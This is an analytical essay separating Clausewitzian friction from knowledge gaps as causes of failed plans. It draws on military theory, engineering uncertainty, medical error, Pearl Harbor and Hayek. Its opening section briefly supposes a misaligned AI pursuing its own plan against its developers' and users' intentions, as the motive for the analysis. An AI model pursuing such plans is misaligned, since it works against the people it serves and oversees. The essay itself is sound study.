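# Friction and Missing Knowledge as Causes of Plan Failure

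## What Clausewitz called friction and what counts as a knowledge gap

Sometimes a plan fails where a better-informed or cleverer planner would clearly have succeeded. For example, a general attacks a ridge he believes is empty, when a single patrol the evening before would have found the guns on it. In other cases it is hard to see what the planner should have done differently. The orders were sound, but a messenger's horse went lame, fog came down and the reserve arrived two hours late. Military writers call such mishaps "friction", a term they take from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), but Clausewitz also used it for missing knowledge, such as the general's ignorance of the guns.

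The difference between friction and missing knowledge also matters outside war. Aviation, medicine and spaceflight all have records of plans that went wrong, and people who work on AI safety ask how far a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) could get with its own plan. If most plans fail because the planner lacks facts, a planner who is better at finding facts and reasoning from them should fail much less often. But extra intelligence helps less, or has to help in some other way, if most plans fail because of breakdowns, accidents and slips.

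### Friction in Clausewitz's writing

Clausewitz first used "friction" in a narrow sense, for the resistance of one's own organisation to a sound decision. The defence analyst Barry Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces the word to a letter Clausewitz wrote to his future wife, Marie von Brühl, on 29 September 1806. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that "constant friction with the opinions of others" was paralysing his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. Less than three weeks later, the French destroyed that army at Jena and Auerstedt. In a lecture of 1811, Clausewitz attributed friction to chance events and to the many difficulties that keep people from executing a precise plan accurately. He had not yet included missing knowledge among its causes.

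Clausewitz added ignorance as a cause of friction a year later, in *Principles of War*, which he wrote for his pupil, the Prussian crown prince. He told the prince that a good plan is "no great masterpiece" and that the hard part is sticking to one's principles while carrying it out. He then listed eight causes of friction. The commander knows less about the enemy's position than his plan assumes. Rumour exaggerates the enemy's strength. The commander is unsure where the parts of his own army are. Subordinates declare difficulties insurmountable, results are never as precise as he expected, the army is weaker than it looks from an armchair, supply determines where it can go, and the sights of battle shake his faith in what he worked out beforehand.

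Friction and knowledge gaps are very different problems. Clausewitz remarks that a column often arrives several hours late and nobody can tell why. It is hard to imagine what inquiry would have warned the planner. He also remarks that a sympathetic observer will imagine an army to be a third to a half stronger than it is, and that a commander planning his first operations will naturally make the same mistake. The commander could correct this mistake by reading detailed accounts of earlier wars, which would teach him that armies shrink on campaign. Clausewitz gives the prince this as one reason to read them.

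*On War*, the unfinished book that Clausewitz's widow published after his death, has the same mixture throughout. His first example in chapter 7 of Book One is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey by evening, an easy four or five leagues on the high road with post-horses. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. Then come hills, bad roads and a dark night, and he is glad just to reach the next station and find miserable lodging there. No single trouble would have stopped him, and Clausewitz attributes the shortfall to "an infinity of petty circumstances". Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, retells the story with an airline passenger whose plane arrives late, changes gates and then needs maintenance, until the crew runs out of permitted hours and the airline cancels the flight.

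Clausewitz uses a battalion to illustrate friction in war. In theory, its commander is responsible for carrying out the order, and discipline makes the men move as one. In practice, the battalion is still made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay or something worse. Danger, exhaustion and weather make this more likely. Fog can keep troops from seeing the enemy in time, a battery from firing at the right moment and a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours and leave the cavalry stuck in heavy ground. Unlike a machine, which has friction at only a few points, an army has it everywhere, so chance can interfere anywhere. Clausewitz compares acting in war to moving through water, where even walking is difficult. He says that theorists who have never been in the water can teach only how to walk, which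 everyone already knows.

These examples involve missing knowledge to different degrees. The hills and the bad roads were there the day before, and anyone who had made the journey could have described them. Finding out about the horses in advance would have been harder, since the traveller would have needed news from a station hours ahead, and news then moved about as fast as he did. The fog hides the enemy, which is a matter of knowledge, but it also spoils the timing of the guns, which need not be. Clausewitz had no reason to separate these cases, because he wanted a single idea for whatever distinguishes "real War from War on paper", and a hidden enemy and a muddy field both do that.

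Clausewitz explicitly includes bad information in friction. Chapter 6 deals with information, by which he means all the knowledge one has of the enemy and his country. He thinks most reports in war are false and that fear multiplies the falsehoods, and he calls the difficulty of seeing things correctly one of the greatest sources of friction. In Chapter 8 he lists danger, bodily exertion, information and friction as the elements that make war a resistant medium, and groups all four under the name "general friction". The word "friction" therefore refers both to the whole and to one of its parts, which has confused readers ever since. A commander who runs into an undiscovered battery and a commander who loses a day to rain have both met general friction in this sense.

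### Watts's eight sources

Watts set out to make a tidier list of the sources of friction than the one Clausewitz left. He starts with two lists in Book One of *On War* that don't match. Chapter 3 gives the elements of war's atmosphere as danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance, while chapter 8 replaces the last two with information and friction. Watts treats uncertainty and information as one item but keeps chance and friction separate, because he uses friction here "in the narrow sense", a term he takes from the historian Peter Paret, to mean the resistance that arises simply because an army is made up of many people. He adds three more sources from elsewhere in *On War* to these five, and the resulting eight differ from the eight that Clausewitz gave the crown prince.

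| Source in Watts's list | How it spoils a plan | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The threat of death or mutilation stops people thinking clearly and acting effectively | Execution |
| Physical exertion | Exhaustion has much the same effect | Execution |
| Uncertain and imperfect information | People act on a false picture, or lose the resolve to act | Knowledge |
| Resistance within one's own forces | Many men and machines hinder one another | Execution |
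| Chance events | Good or bad luck that nobody could readily foresee | Chance |
| Physical and political limits on force | A side cannot use, or may not use, all its strength | Neither |
| Interaction with the enemy | An opponent with a will of his own reacts | Part knowledge, part chance |
| Disconnect between ends and means | The chosen means cannot bring about the aim | Neither |

Watts does not make the classification in the right-hand column, and some of the entries are arguable. Danger and exertion, for instance, damage a commander's judgment as well as his troops' performance. The entry on the enemy has to be split, because a spy might find out where the enemy's guns stand tonight, but the enemy's general may not yet have decided what he will do after tomorrow's attack.

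Limits on force fit oddly in the list because planners usually know about them. Watts gives the example of the Cold War, when American and Soviet policymakers both came to see that an all-out nuclear exchange could serve no useful purpose. A limit like that narrows the choice of plans but does not make a particular plan fail during execution.

Watts's example of a mismatch between ends and means is Vietnam, where the US Army's search-and-destroy operations, with their attention to body counts, and the gradual bombing of the North were unsuitable for building a South Vietnam that could defend itself. A planner can make that kind of mistake while knowing every relevant fact, but it can also result from a missing fact. According to Watts, Ho Chi Minh worked out in the 1940s that his side would defeat France as long as its losses were no more than ten times the French ones. An American planner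 who knew of that calculation and took it seriously would have had little reason to measure progress by body counts.

So only one of the eight sources is purely about knowledge, and four are about execution or chance. Not much follows from the count, because a list of sources doesn't show how often each one makes a plan fail. (Watts has evidence on that from air combat and the 1991 Gulf War.) It does matter that Watts still lists information separately when he later cuts the list to three: human physical and mental limits, the scattering of information across space and time, and the nonlinearity of combat, in which small differences can grow into large ones.

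### A narrower sense of friction

Critics have objected that general friction covers so much of war that it is a poor tool for analysing it. Watts answers that Clausewitz made the concept broad deliberately, to connect war in the abstract with war as it is, though Watts allows that dividing the concept could prove fruitful. This seems a fair defence of Clausewitz, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether a better planner would have succeeded. General friction includes the planner's ignorance, so attributing a plan's failure to friction leaves that question open.

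The same difficulty affects claims about technology. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner, 2024) argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some aspects of friction while they amplify others and perhaps add new ones. To say which aspects, one has to separate the concept into its parts. The parts also need different remedies, since sending for another report does not help cavalry in the mud. Clausewitz knew of only one thing that reduces friction, an army's habituation to war. But for doubtful reports, he advised the crown prince to compare them and send out for more, which would very often expose the false ones at once.

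There is precedent for separating friction from gaps in knowledge. The U.S. Marine Corps' statement of doctrine, *Warfighting*, discusses friction and uncertainty under separate headings. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, finds two notions in Clausewitz's own use of "friction". One is physical resistance, which drains an army's effort. The other resembles noise on a line, which garbles orders on their way down and intelligence on its way up. He adds that the fog of war has less to do with a lack of information than with distortion and overload.

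A knowledge gap is a fact or rule that the planner lacked, could have obtained before acting, and would have used to choose a better plan. The guns on the ridge qualify if a patrol could have found them. The rule that armies shrink on campaign also qualifies. A decision the enemy has not yet made does not qualify, because nobody could have obtained it. The name of the enemy's colonel does not qualify either if learning it would not have changed the plan.

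"Friction" on its own means whatever still makes a plan fail when the planner has all the knowledge obtainable before acting. It covers chance, breakdowns, human error and small faults that interact. It also covers irreducible uncertainty, which no further data or better model available to the planner would remove (engineers call it aleatory). This meaning is much narrower than "general friction", which remains the name for Clausewitz's whole concept, but wider than Paret's narrow sense, since it includes weather and luck. It is close to Garard's "friction proper", the small unforeseeable things as distinct from danger, exertion and information, but it also includes cases where frightened or exhausted soldiers bungle a sound order.

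Planning errors and execution errors correspond only roughly to these causes. An execution error is a failure to carry out correctly a step that was rightly chosen and understood, and it belongs to friction. A planning error is a wrong choice of what to do. It often comes from a knowledge gap, but a planner can also have all the facts and reason badly from them, as in the mismatch of ends and means. The opening question therefore has to cover a cleverer planner as well as a better-informed one.

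Watts doubts that the two causes can be separated. He argues that the limits of the people taking part cannot be isolated from the way information is scattered among them. Clausewitz describes a commander who makes a good plan, then arrives on the field, sees terrible things, hears bad news from every side and wrongly concludes that he was mistaken. By the definitions above this counts as friction, because the commander had the knowledge he needed when he made the plan. It still resembles a failure of knowledge, because he lost confidence in the plan after receiving new information. Other failures will have both causes, such as a fact that nobody checked and a run of bad luck, so the definitions classify causes rather than whole failures.

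### Bungay's three gaps

Stephen Bungay, a military historian and business consultant, divides the subject differently, into three gaps, in *The Art of Action* (2011), a book that applies Clausewitz to companies. As Neville Parton's review of the book describes them, leaders have a knowledge gap when they know less than they would like, an alignment gap when their people do something other than what was wanted of them, and an effects gap when actions produce something other than the expected result. ("Alignment" here concerns subordinates and their orders, not AI.) *Closing Implementation Gaps*, in strategy+business, places the knowledge gap between plans and outcomes, the alignment gap between plans and actions, and the effects gap between actions and outcomes.

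Bungay's knowledge gap is the broader of the two concepts with that name. It covers anything a commander would like to know, including things nobody could have found out, which belong under friction. His alignment gap is mostly friction. The historian Martin Samuels (2014), in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, matches it to Clausewitz's example of a battalion in which one unimportant man holds everything up. Some of it may still be ignorance, as when a commander could have learned beforehand that a unit was in no state to obey.

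The effects gap is harder to classify than the others. An action can miss its aim through bad luck or because the planner misunderstood what such actions do, and better study might have corrected that misunderstanding. The passage from Clausewitz that Samuels attaches to this gap is about decisive details that only the people on the spot knew. Whether the commander had a knowledge gap depends on whether those details could have reached him before he gave the order.

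According to Parton, organisations that suffer from the three gaps typically drift towards central control, more detailed metrics and finally paralysis. Bungay prefers mission command, a practice he traces to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke. The superior states only the essential intent, each level works out what it must do to achieve it, and people may adjust their actions as events unfold. The general still does not know whether a ford is passable, but the captain standing beside it does and is free to act on what he sees. Samuels points out that this arrangement suits armies that regard war as chaotic and therefore expect subordinates to usually know the local situation better than their superiors. The Soviet Army seems to have taken the opposite view. It held that warfare followed laws which commanders could use to plan in advance, and it expected subordinates to follow the plan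 exactly.

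## A test for telling the two causes apart

Mission command and the Soviet approach rest on different beliefs about how much a commander can know before the fighting starts. For any particular plan, one can check by imagining the attempt over again. The aim, the resources and the circumstances stay the same, but the planner now holds every fact he could have obtained beforehand and draws the right conclusions from them. Failures that disappear in this replay came from missing knowledge or bad reasoning, and failures that remain are friction. (To separate bad reasoning from missing knowledge, give the facts to the original planner first, and only then put a better one in his place.)

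In the replay, the general who attacked the ridge does better because he knows about the guns and goes round them. The replay doesn't help the general whose messenger's horse went lame, since nobody could have told him the evening before that this would happen.

A single replay proves little. The general who goes round the ridge may still lose because fog comes down on the new road, but that wouldn't show that the guns had not mattered. We have to use numbers to compare failure rates over many imagined attempts.

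### Two plans for one site

Suppose a raiding party wants to seize documents from a site that is as likely to be defended as not. Plan 1 is a quick dash by a few lightly armed people. Plan 2 is slower and heavier, which helps against guards, but at an undefended site it often gives the staff time to burn the documents. The hypothetical success rates are:

| | Undefended site | Defended site | Average |
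|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Plan 2 | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Whichever plan suits the site | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A planner who can't tell whether a site is defended should pick Plan 1, and will fail 40% of the time. If the planner could tell, they would use Plan 1 at undefended sites and Plan 2 at defended ones, and would fail 20% of the time. So missing knowledge causes half of the uninformed planner's failures, and friction causes the other half.

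The whole improvement comes from the defended sites. In 100 raids, about 50 will be against defended sites, where Plan 1 fails 35 times and Plan 2 only 15. At the other 50, Plan 1 is the choice with or without the knowledge, so 5 raids fail in both cases.

The test gives a rate of failure due to the missing fact, but it can rarely show whether that fact caused a particular failure. Plan 2 can fail on a day when Plan 1 would have worked, so switching might rescue all 35 of the failed raids at defended sites and lose the 15 that had succeeded, or it might rescue 20 and lose none. The planner gains 20 successful raids either way, so we can't tell from the total which raids the missing fact ruined.

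The result also depends on the planner's alternatives. If Plan 2 worked at only 25% of defended sites, the informed planner would use Plan 1 everywhere and fail 40% of the time, just like the uninformed one. Friction would then account for all the failures, because knowing about the defences would not have changed the plan.

### Which facts were obtainable

Engineers who estimate the chance that a bridge or a reactor will fail make a similar distinction. They contrast aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty, which comes from chance, with epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would reduce. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission training lecture, classifies the number of times a relief valve will operate before it fails as aleatory and the valve's true failure rate as epistemic. The lecture's industry-wide records show 214 failures in 75,452 trials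 of emergency diesel generators, so analysts know that failure rate, about 0.3%, quite precisely. They know the rate for explosive valves much less well, from 3 failures in 713 trials. However many past trials there are, an operator cannot use them to determine whether a generator will start tonight.

The two usually occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers have to estimate how much it varies from limited records. They also calculate a failure probability of 0.27% for a structure whose strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and whose load averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If the true average strength were 45, the same formula would give about 1%. More testing could show which figure is right, but it would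 not remove the random variation in strength and load that produces either one.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory if he doesn't. The classification therefore depends on the modeller, not on nature. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture, whether a crack spreads through a weld depends on local conditions such as the copper content. An analyst treats those conditions as a matter of chance for a weld picked at random, but somebody could measure them for a particular weld.

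The same holds for a coin toss. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty of this practical sort from randomness that is built into fundamental physics. For a planner the two come to the same thing, since he can act on neither. (Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that even excellent measurements soon stop helping.)

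An uncertainty can also change category over time. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* applies an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to chatbots. While a chatbot can still ask the user another question, its uncertainty is reducible. Once it stops asking and answers, the remaining uncertainty is aleatory until it has a new question to ask. A general can likewise learn about the guns on the evening before the attack, but not once it is too late for a patrol to go out and return.

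It also matters where the planner looks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as whatever more data would remove, conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. In Young's example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Observations at one place are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, and an observation at a second place reveals it exactly. Someone predicting what the second place will show can collect observations at the first forever without becoming less uncertain, but a single observation at the second removes the uncertainty. Young therefore uses three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

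A general could question a thousand deserters from a regiment that was never near the ridge and still not learn about the guns, although one patrol would find them. Young also covers the mixed case, in which a small fraction of the observations come from the right place. The uncertainty then shrinks, but the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If one deserter in 500 had been on the ridge, the general would need to question hundreds. In the replay, the planner should therefore have every source that was open to him, including those he never thought of using.

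*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories. The table of raids has columns for defended and undefended sites, and a site the enemy has set up as a trap fits neither. Whoever runs the replay has to choose the columns, so the replay cannot reveal a fact that neither the planner nor the reviewer has thought of.

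Even if the labels are arbitrary, they can change a decision. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) modelled the pressure at which a weld in a reactor's pipework would burst after 60 years of possible cracking, in a draft report for the US Department of Energy, *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*. In seven of their eight cases, they kept the inputs the same and changed only which ones they called aleatory and which epistemic. The labels made almost no difference when they pooled all the results. But a cautious engineer might rely instead on an average burst pressure that has a 95% chance of being exceeded, and that figure varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, compared with an operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals.

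Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the distinction also matters because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Suppose the party raids ten sites with Plan 1, and a single enemy order, unknown to the planner, has put guards on all ten or on none. On average four raids fail, just as they would if each site's defences were independent, but the probability that all ten fail is about 1 in 70 instead of about 1 in 9,500. A planner who treated the one unknown order as ten independent risks would hardly consider total failure.

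Li and colleagues insist for similar reasons that engineers should keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and complain that many still mix them up. It is doubtful that the usual methods in machine learning can separate them at all. The ICLR post reports a study of twelve methods in which the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they were measuring much the same thing. The post also shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. For example, a model may have narrowed the possibilities down to "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if researchers measure how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero if they count how many remain.

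The counterfactual test avoids some of this trouble because it does not need a general theory of uncertainty. Anyone applying it must still specify a particular planner, a deadline and the sources that planner could have used. Without those details, a claim that friction caused half of a set of failures has no clear meaning.

### Why a variance split gives a different share

A statistician might instead calculate how much of the variation in Plan 1's results comes from whether the site is defended. Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The variance is then the success rate times the failure rate, which for Plan 1 overall is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At undefended sites it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and at defended sites 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average of those two, 0.15, is the variation that remains when one knows whether the site is defended.

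The rest is variation between the two sorts of site. Their success rates, 0.9 and 0.3, each lie 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.6, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. So the split is

0.24 = 0.09 (between the cases) + 0.15 (within them)

and knowledge accounts for 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%, where the replay gave 50%.

Both figures are correct. The 37.5% measures how much knowing about the defences would improve a forecast of Plan 1's result. The 50% is the share of failures the planner could avoid by switching plans. The variance calculation does not include Plan 2. If Plan 2 worked at only 25% of defended sites, knowing about the defences would prevent no failures, but knowledge's share of the variance would still be 37.5%.

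*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains why such measures disagree. It argues that the aleatoric–epistemic vocabulary is incoherent because researchers have attached several different quantities to each word. It proposes starting from a decision and measuring uncertainty by the expected loss from the best available action, so different decisions call for different measures. If a forecaster must name a number and his penalty is the square of his error, the measure is variance, and learning about the defences cuts it from 0.24 to 0.15. If he must state a probability and the penalty is logarithmic, the measure is entropy, and the same fact cuts it by only about 30%. If a planner loses one unit for each failed raid and can choose between the plans, learning that fact cuts his expected loss from 0.40 to 0.20.

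Someone who wants to know whether a better-informed planner would have succeeded needs the last of these figures. When nobody knows how the alternative plans would have turned out, a variance split can give a rough estimate, but it may be too high or too low.

### Medical error and the particular case

In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre drew a related distinction for doctors. They argued that medical error can come from "necessary fallibility", which arises from the particularity of each case, as well as from ignorance and ineptitude. Ignorance here is a gap in current medical knowledge, and ineptitude is a doctor's failure, through negligence or wilfulness, to apply existing knowledge.

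Gorovitz and MacIntyre compare ice cubes with hurricanes. Ice cubes are much alike, so anyone can predict that one will melt in the oven. Each hurricane has its own history and continually affects, and is affected by, the sea and the polar ice. To predict it perfectly, a meteorologist would need to know every relevant law of nature and have a complete description of the world. They think patients are like hurricanes in this respect. What doctors know about patients holds only "characteristically and for the most part", and an exception is no reason to discard the rule. Even an "Olympian" physician who knew every general principle that medicine could ever discover would sometimes harm a patient.

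This Olympian physician resembles the informed planner in the replay but knows general rules that nobody has discovered yet. The informed planner knows only what he could have found out in time, though that includes facts about the individual case. Each of the three sources of medical error can therefore count as either a knowledge gap or friction.

Ignorance can be either friction or a knowledge gap. If no study has yet found a drug's side effect, a doctor who prescribes the drug this afternoon cannot learn of it, and the harm counts as friction. For a research institute with ten years to spare, the same side effect would be a knowledge gap. Ineptitude can also be either. A doctor who never looked up a known drug interaction had a knowledge gap, while one who knew the right dose but wrote down the wrong one made an execution error, which is friction. Some particular facts are easy to get,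 such as an allergy in the patient's notes at another hospital.

Gorovitz and MacIntyre's example of smallpox vaccination shows that new research can change which cause a failure is assigned to. They put the risk of a dangerous reaction at 1 in 1,200, and say there must be reasons why some people react badly, though nobody knows what they are. But if researchers found a marker in the blood, doctors could test for it, and a reaction in an untested patient would then be due to missing knowledge. So the example may illustrate ordinary ignorance rather than necessary fallibility. The case for necessary fallibility is stronger where the outcome depends on what will happen to the patient after treatment, which no test could reveal.

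Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objects that the theory has counter-intuitive consequences, because it makes some error a necessary result of medicine's reliance on induction. Perhaps "error" is the wrong word for a sound decision that turns out badly, but the test doesn't depend on that word. If a doctor chose the best treatment on all the obtainable facts and the patient still died, the cause was friction.

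As Gorovitz and MacIntyre say, the size of this fallibility in any given field is an empirical question, and answering it takes systematic records of failed predictions. They complained that doctors did not usually keep such records, and British horse-racing correspondents were the only profession they could think of that published all its failed predictions.

### Hindsight, joint causes and the price of facts

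After a defeat, everybody knows which fact mattered. A reviewer who has heard about the guns on the ridge will notice the one report that mentioned them, and may overlook a dozen false reports of guns on other hills. To be fair to the general, the replay has to include all the reports he had and whatever he could have done to check them.

A worse mistake is to use the outcome itself in the replay. Suppose a reviewer asks of each failed raid whether the other plan would have worked that day. Nobody could have known that beforehand. If the two plans' luck is independent, a planner with such foresight would fail only when both plans were going to fail, which is 13.5% of the time. A planner who knows only whether the site is defended fails 20% of the time, so the reviewer would be blaming ignorance for failures that friction caused. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by following Gorovitz and MacIntyre's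 rule for malpractice, which is to ask whether the doctor's action was justifiable as performed, whether or not the patient was injured.

Failures with several necessary causes are a deeper problem. Suppose a convoy sets out without knowing that a bridge ahead is down, and then its radio breaks, so nobody can tell it to turn back. Either knowing about the bridge or having a working radio would have saved the convoy. The replay changes only what the planner knows, so this counts as a knowledge failure. An analyst who repaired the radio instead would attribute the same failure to friction, and the shares from the two methods could add up to more than 100%. Watts's doubt that the two causes can be separated applies most strongly to cases like this. The 50% in the raiding example means that better knowledge would have prevented half the failures, though friction may also have contributed to them.

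Sometimes either cause would have been enough by itself. If the lorries were going to break down on any road, the convoy also fails in the replay, so the test does not count the planner's ignorance of the bridge as a cause.

The test also supplies facts without a real patrol, which takes time and may alert the enemy. In the raiding example, certain knowledge of the defences raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, so scouting can add at most 20 percentage points. If scouting also lowered the success rate by 25 points by alerting the enemy, the planner would do better not to scout. A scout who is right 80% of the time raises the success rate to 71%, a little over half the gain from certainty. A scout who is right 55% of the time is no use, because the planner should choose Plan 1 whatever the scout reports.

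Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure of expected uncertainty reduction includes it as a special case. By the definition used here, a fact that was not worth the resources needed to obtain it still counts as a knowledge gap, since the planner could have obtained it, but he made no mistake in going without it. The replay with free facts therefore gives the most that better knowledge could have achieved. A sensible planner would have gained that amount minus the resources spent on finding out, which depend a good deal on how much he can work out from what he already has.

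## Which knowledge gaps a smarter planner could fill

A planner may lack a fact for several reasons, and extra intelligence helps with some of them much more than with others. The general who attacked the ridge may have had reports of fresh wheel tracks and of guns missing from their old position, and failed to put them together. A farmer may have watched the guns go up and told nobody. The enemy may have hidden the guns under branches. Or there may have been no clues, and the general could only have learned what was on the ridge by sending a patrol. Better reasoning would be enough by itself only if he already had the reports. Otherwise he needs information from a farmer, a spy or a patrol, although a clever general will have a better idea of where to look for it.

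### Pearl Harbor and the signals in hand

The best-known study of people who failed to use the facts they had is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. As Watts summarises it, the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. Codebreakers were reading Japan's top-priority diplomatic messages and some of the codes that Japanese agents used in American ports. The embassy in Tokyo sent home very good political analysis, and American newspaper correspondents there made accurate predictions. Wohlstetter thought that the Americans lacked only the date, the list of targets and a correct estimate of how desperate and daring the Japanese were. (That is quite a lot to lack.)

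She argued that the useful signals were mixed in with many useless and misleading ones, which she called noise. Earlier alerts had been false alarms. Commanders in Hawaii were watching for sabotage more than for an attack, because the prevailing theory was that Japan would attack Siberia. The Japanese hid some signals and planted others. People also tend to notice the signals that support what they already expect.

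A hypothetical calculation shows what better reasoning could add. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 1,000, and one type of warning sign appears in 90% of the weeks before an attack but only 5% of other weeks. An officer who sees one sign should put the chance of an attack at about 2%. With two independent signs it is about 24%, and with three it is about 85%. If three officers each see a different sign, all of them may be right to do nothing, although anyone who knew of all three should sound the alarm.

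This advantage shrinks if the signs are not independent. Preparations for a war elsewhere in the Pacific would produce many of the same signs as preparations for a raid on Hawaii, so three signs might be little better evidence of a raid than one. The starting estimate also matters. An officer who thought the Japanese far too cautious for such a raid, and initially put its probability at 1 in 100,000, would raise that to only about 5.5% after seeing all three signs. Wohlstetter found a misjudgment of this kind among officials in Washington, who regarded the fleet's move to Pearl Harbor in 1940 as a deterrent, while the Japanese saw the fleet there as a target.

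Commanders in the Philippines had a much plainer warning. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft did, but the commanders failed to respond quickly, partly because they thought an immediate air attack was impossible. They correctly assumed that all six of Japan's large carriers were at Hawaii, and American intelligence believed that the Zero fighter could not reach the Philippines from Formosa (now Taiwan). But the Japanese had found ways to extend the Zero's range just far enough. More thought might have led someone to doubt the American estimate of that range, but it could hardly have produced the correct figure.

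Later work has made Wohlstetter's account look incomplete. The History News Network notes that she relied on the 39 volumes of hearings from the congressional inquiry of 1945–46 and on published histories. The American navy had intercepted Japanese naval messages that it could not read before the attack. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association dates their decryption to 1945–46. Parker, in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, argues that navy analysts might have predicted the attack if they could have read these messages at the time. The foreword to Parker's longer study, *United States Cryptologic History*, describes the messages as clear signs that Japan was assembling a massive carrier strike force.

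If Parker is right, the Americans had less information than Wohlstetter believed, and they lacked the information that pointed most directly to carriers. The navy already had the messages, so a good enough codebreaker could have read them without new data, but the Japanese had encrypted them to make that too difficult. Greater reasoning ability might have helped more with this gap than with any other in the story.

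Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, a paper from the CIA's archives, considers national stereotypes and wishful thinking. That fits Wohlstetter's remark about expectations but changes what a smarter planner would need. A larger staff of analysts would have helped if noise was the main trouble, but would mostly have repeated the same mistake if the analysts shared a low opinion of the Japanese. Northridge also points out that nobody suspected the presence of the Japanese fleet, which was a matter of missing observations. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* blames both gaps in knowledge of Japanese intentions and poor assessment of the available signs, which seems the most reasonable reading. Better inference would have improved the odds of an alert in Hawaii, but we can't tell by how much.

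Watts, like several later students of surprise attack, concludes from Wohlstetter that the problem is intractable. He also cites the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in October 1973. The day before, no national leader in Israel thought war was imminent. Egypt and Syria had probably planned to attack that May and called it off at the last minute, so an analyst who correctly read the preparations in May would have seemed to raise a false alarm. Another case is Kuwait in 1990, where the emir saw American photographs of Iraqi troops massing on the border and still thought, a day before the invasion, that Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

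Wohlstetter concluded that the uncertainties behind surprise were unlikely to disappear, "though they might be reduced". Watts wants to show that friction will persist in future wars, so he only needs to show that surprise cannot be eliminated. But a defender would still benefit greatly from being surprised half as often.

### What other people know

When somebody else already knows a fact, the planner may only need to ask, but asking is often not enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained why as part of his argument against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He was willing to grant that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which warehouse has surplus stock and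 which cargo ship is about to sail half-empty.

Such knowledge is local, so the planner has to find out who has it. It's also short-lived, since a ship may have sailed by the time a report reaches the capital. Hayek also thought statistics could not capture it, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek's solution was to leave such decisions to the person on the spot and let prices carry the rest of the information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why. A clever planner can also learn from prices that tin has become scarce, without hearing about the mine. But prices don't reflect many useful facts, such as whether a ford is passable.

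Some knowledge is also hard to state. Michael Polanyi, whom Watts cites, called it tacit knowledge and gave the example of recognising a friend's face. Watts adds the example of aircrew who have trained together and can sense how the others will react in an unexpected fight. A questionnaire could not capture all of this knowledge. Hayek argued in a later book that people work out much of what they know only while planning a particular task, so they cannot pass it on beforehand.

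The economist Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of this argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out how it might do so. They argue that AI can turn local and tacit knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and that it lets the headquarters process much more data at once. In their model, if local knowledge cannot move, local managers should own the shops or machines they run. If it can, central ownership is sure to do better when

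λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of local managers, and K is the number of their operations that headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that return that the manager could obtain alone. With ten managers and α at 0.2, λ must be above 6.2 if headquarters can process only two operations. If it can process all ten, 1.24 is enough.

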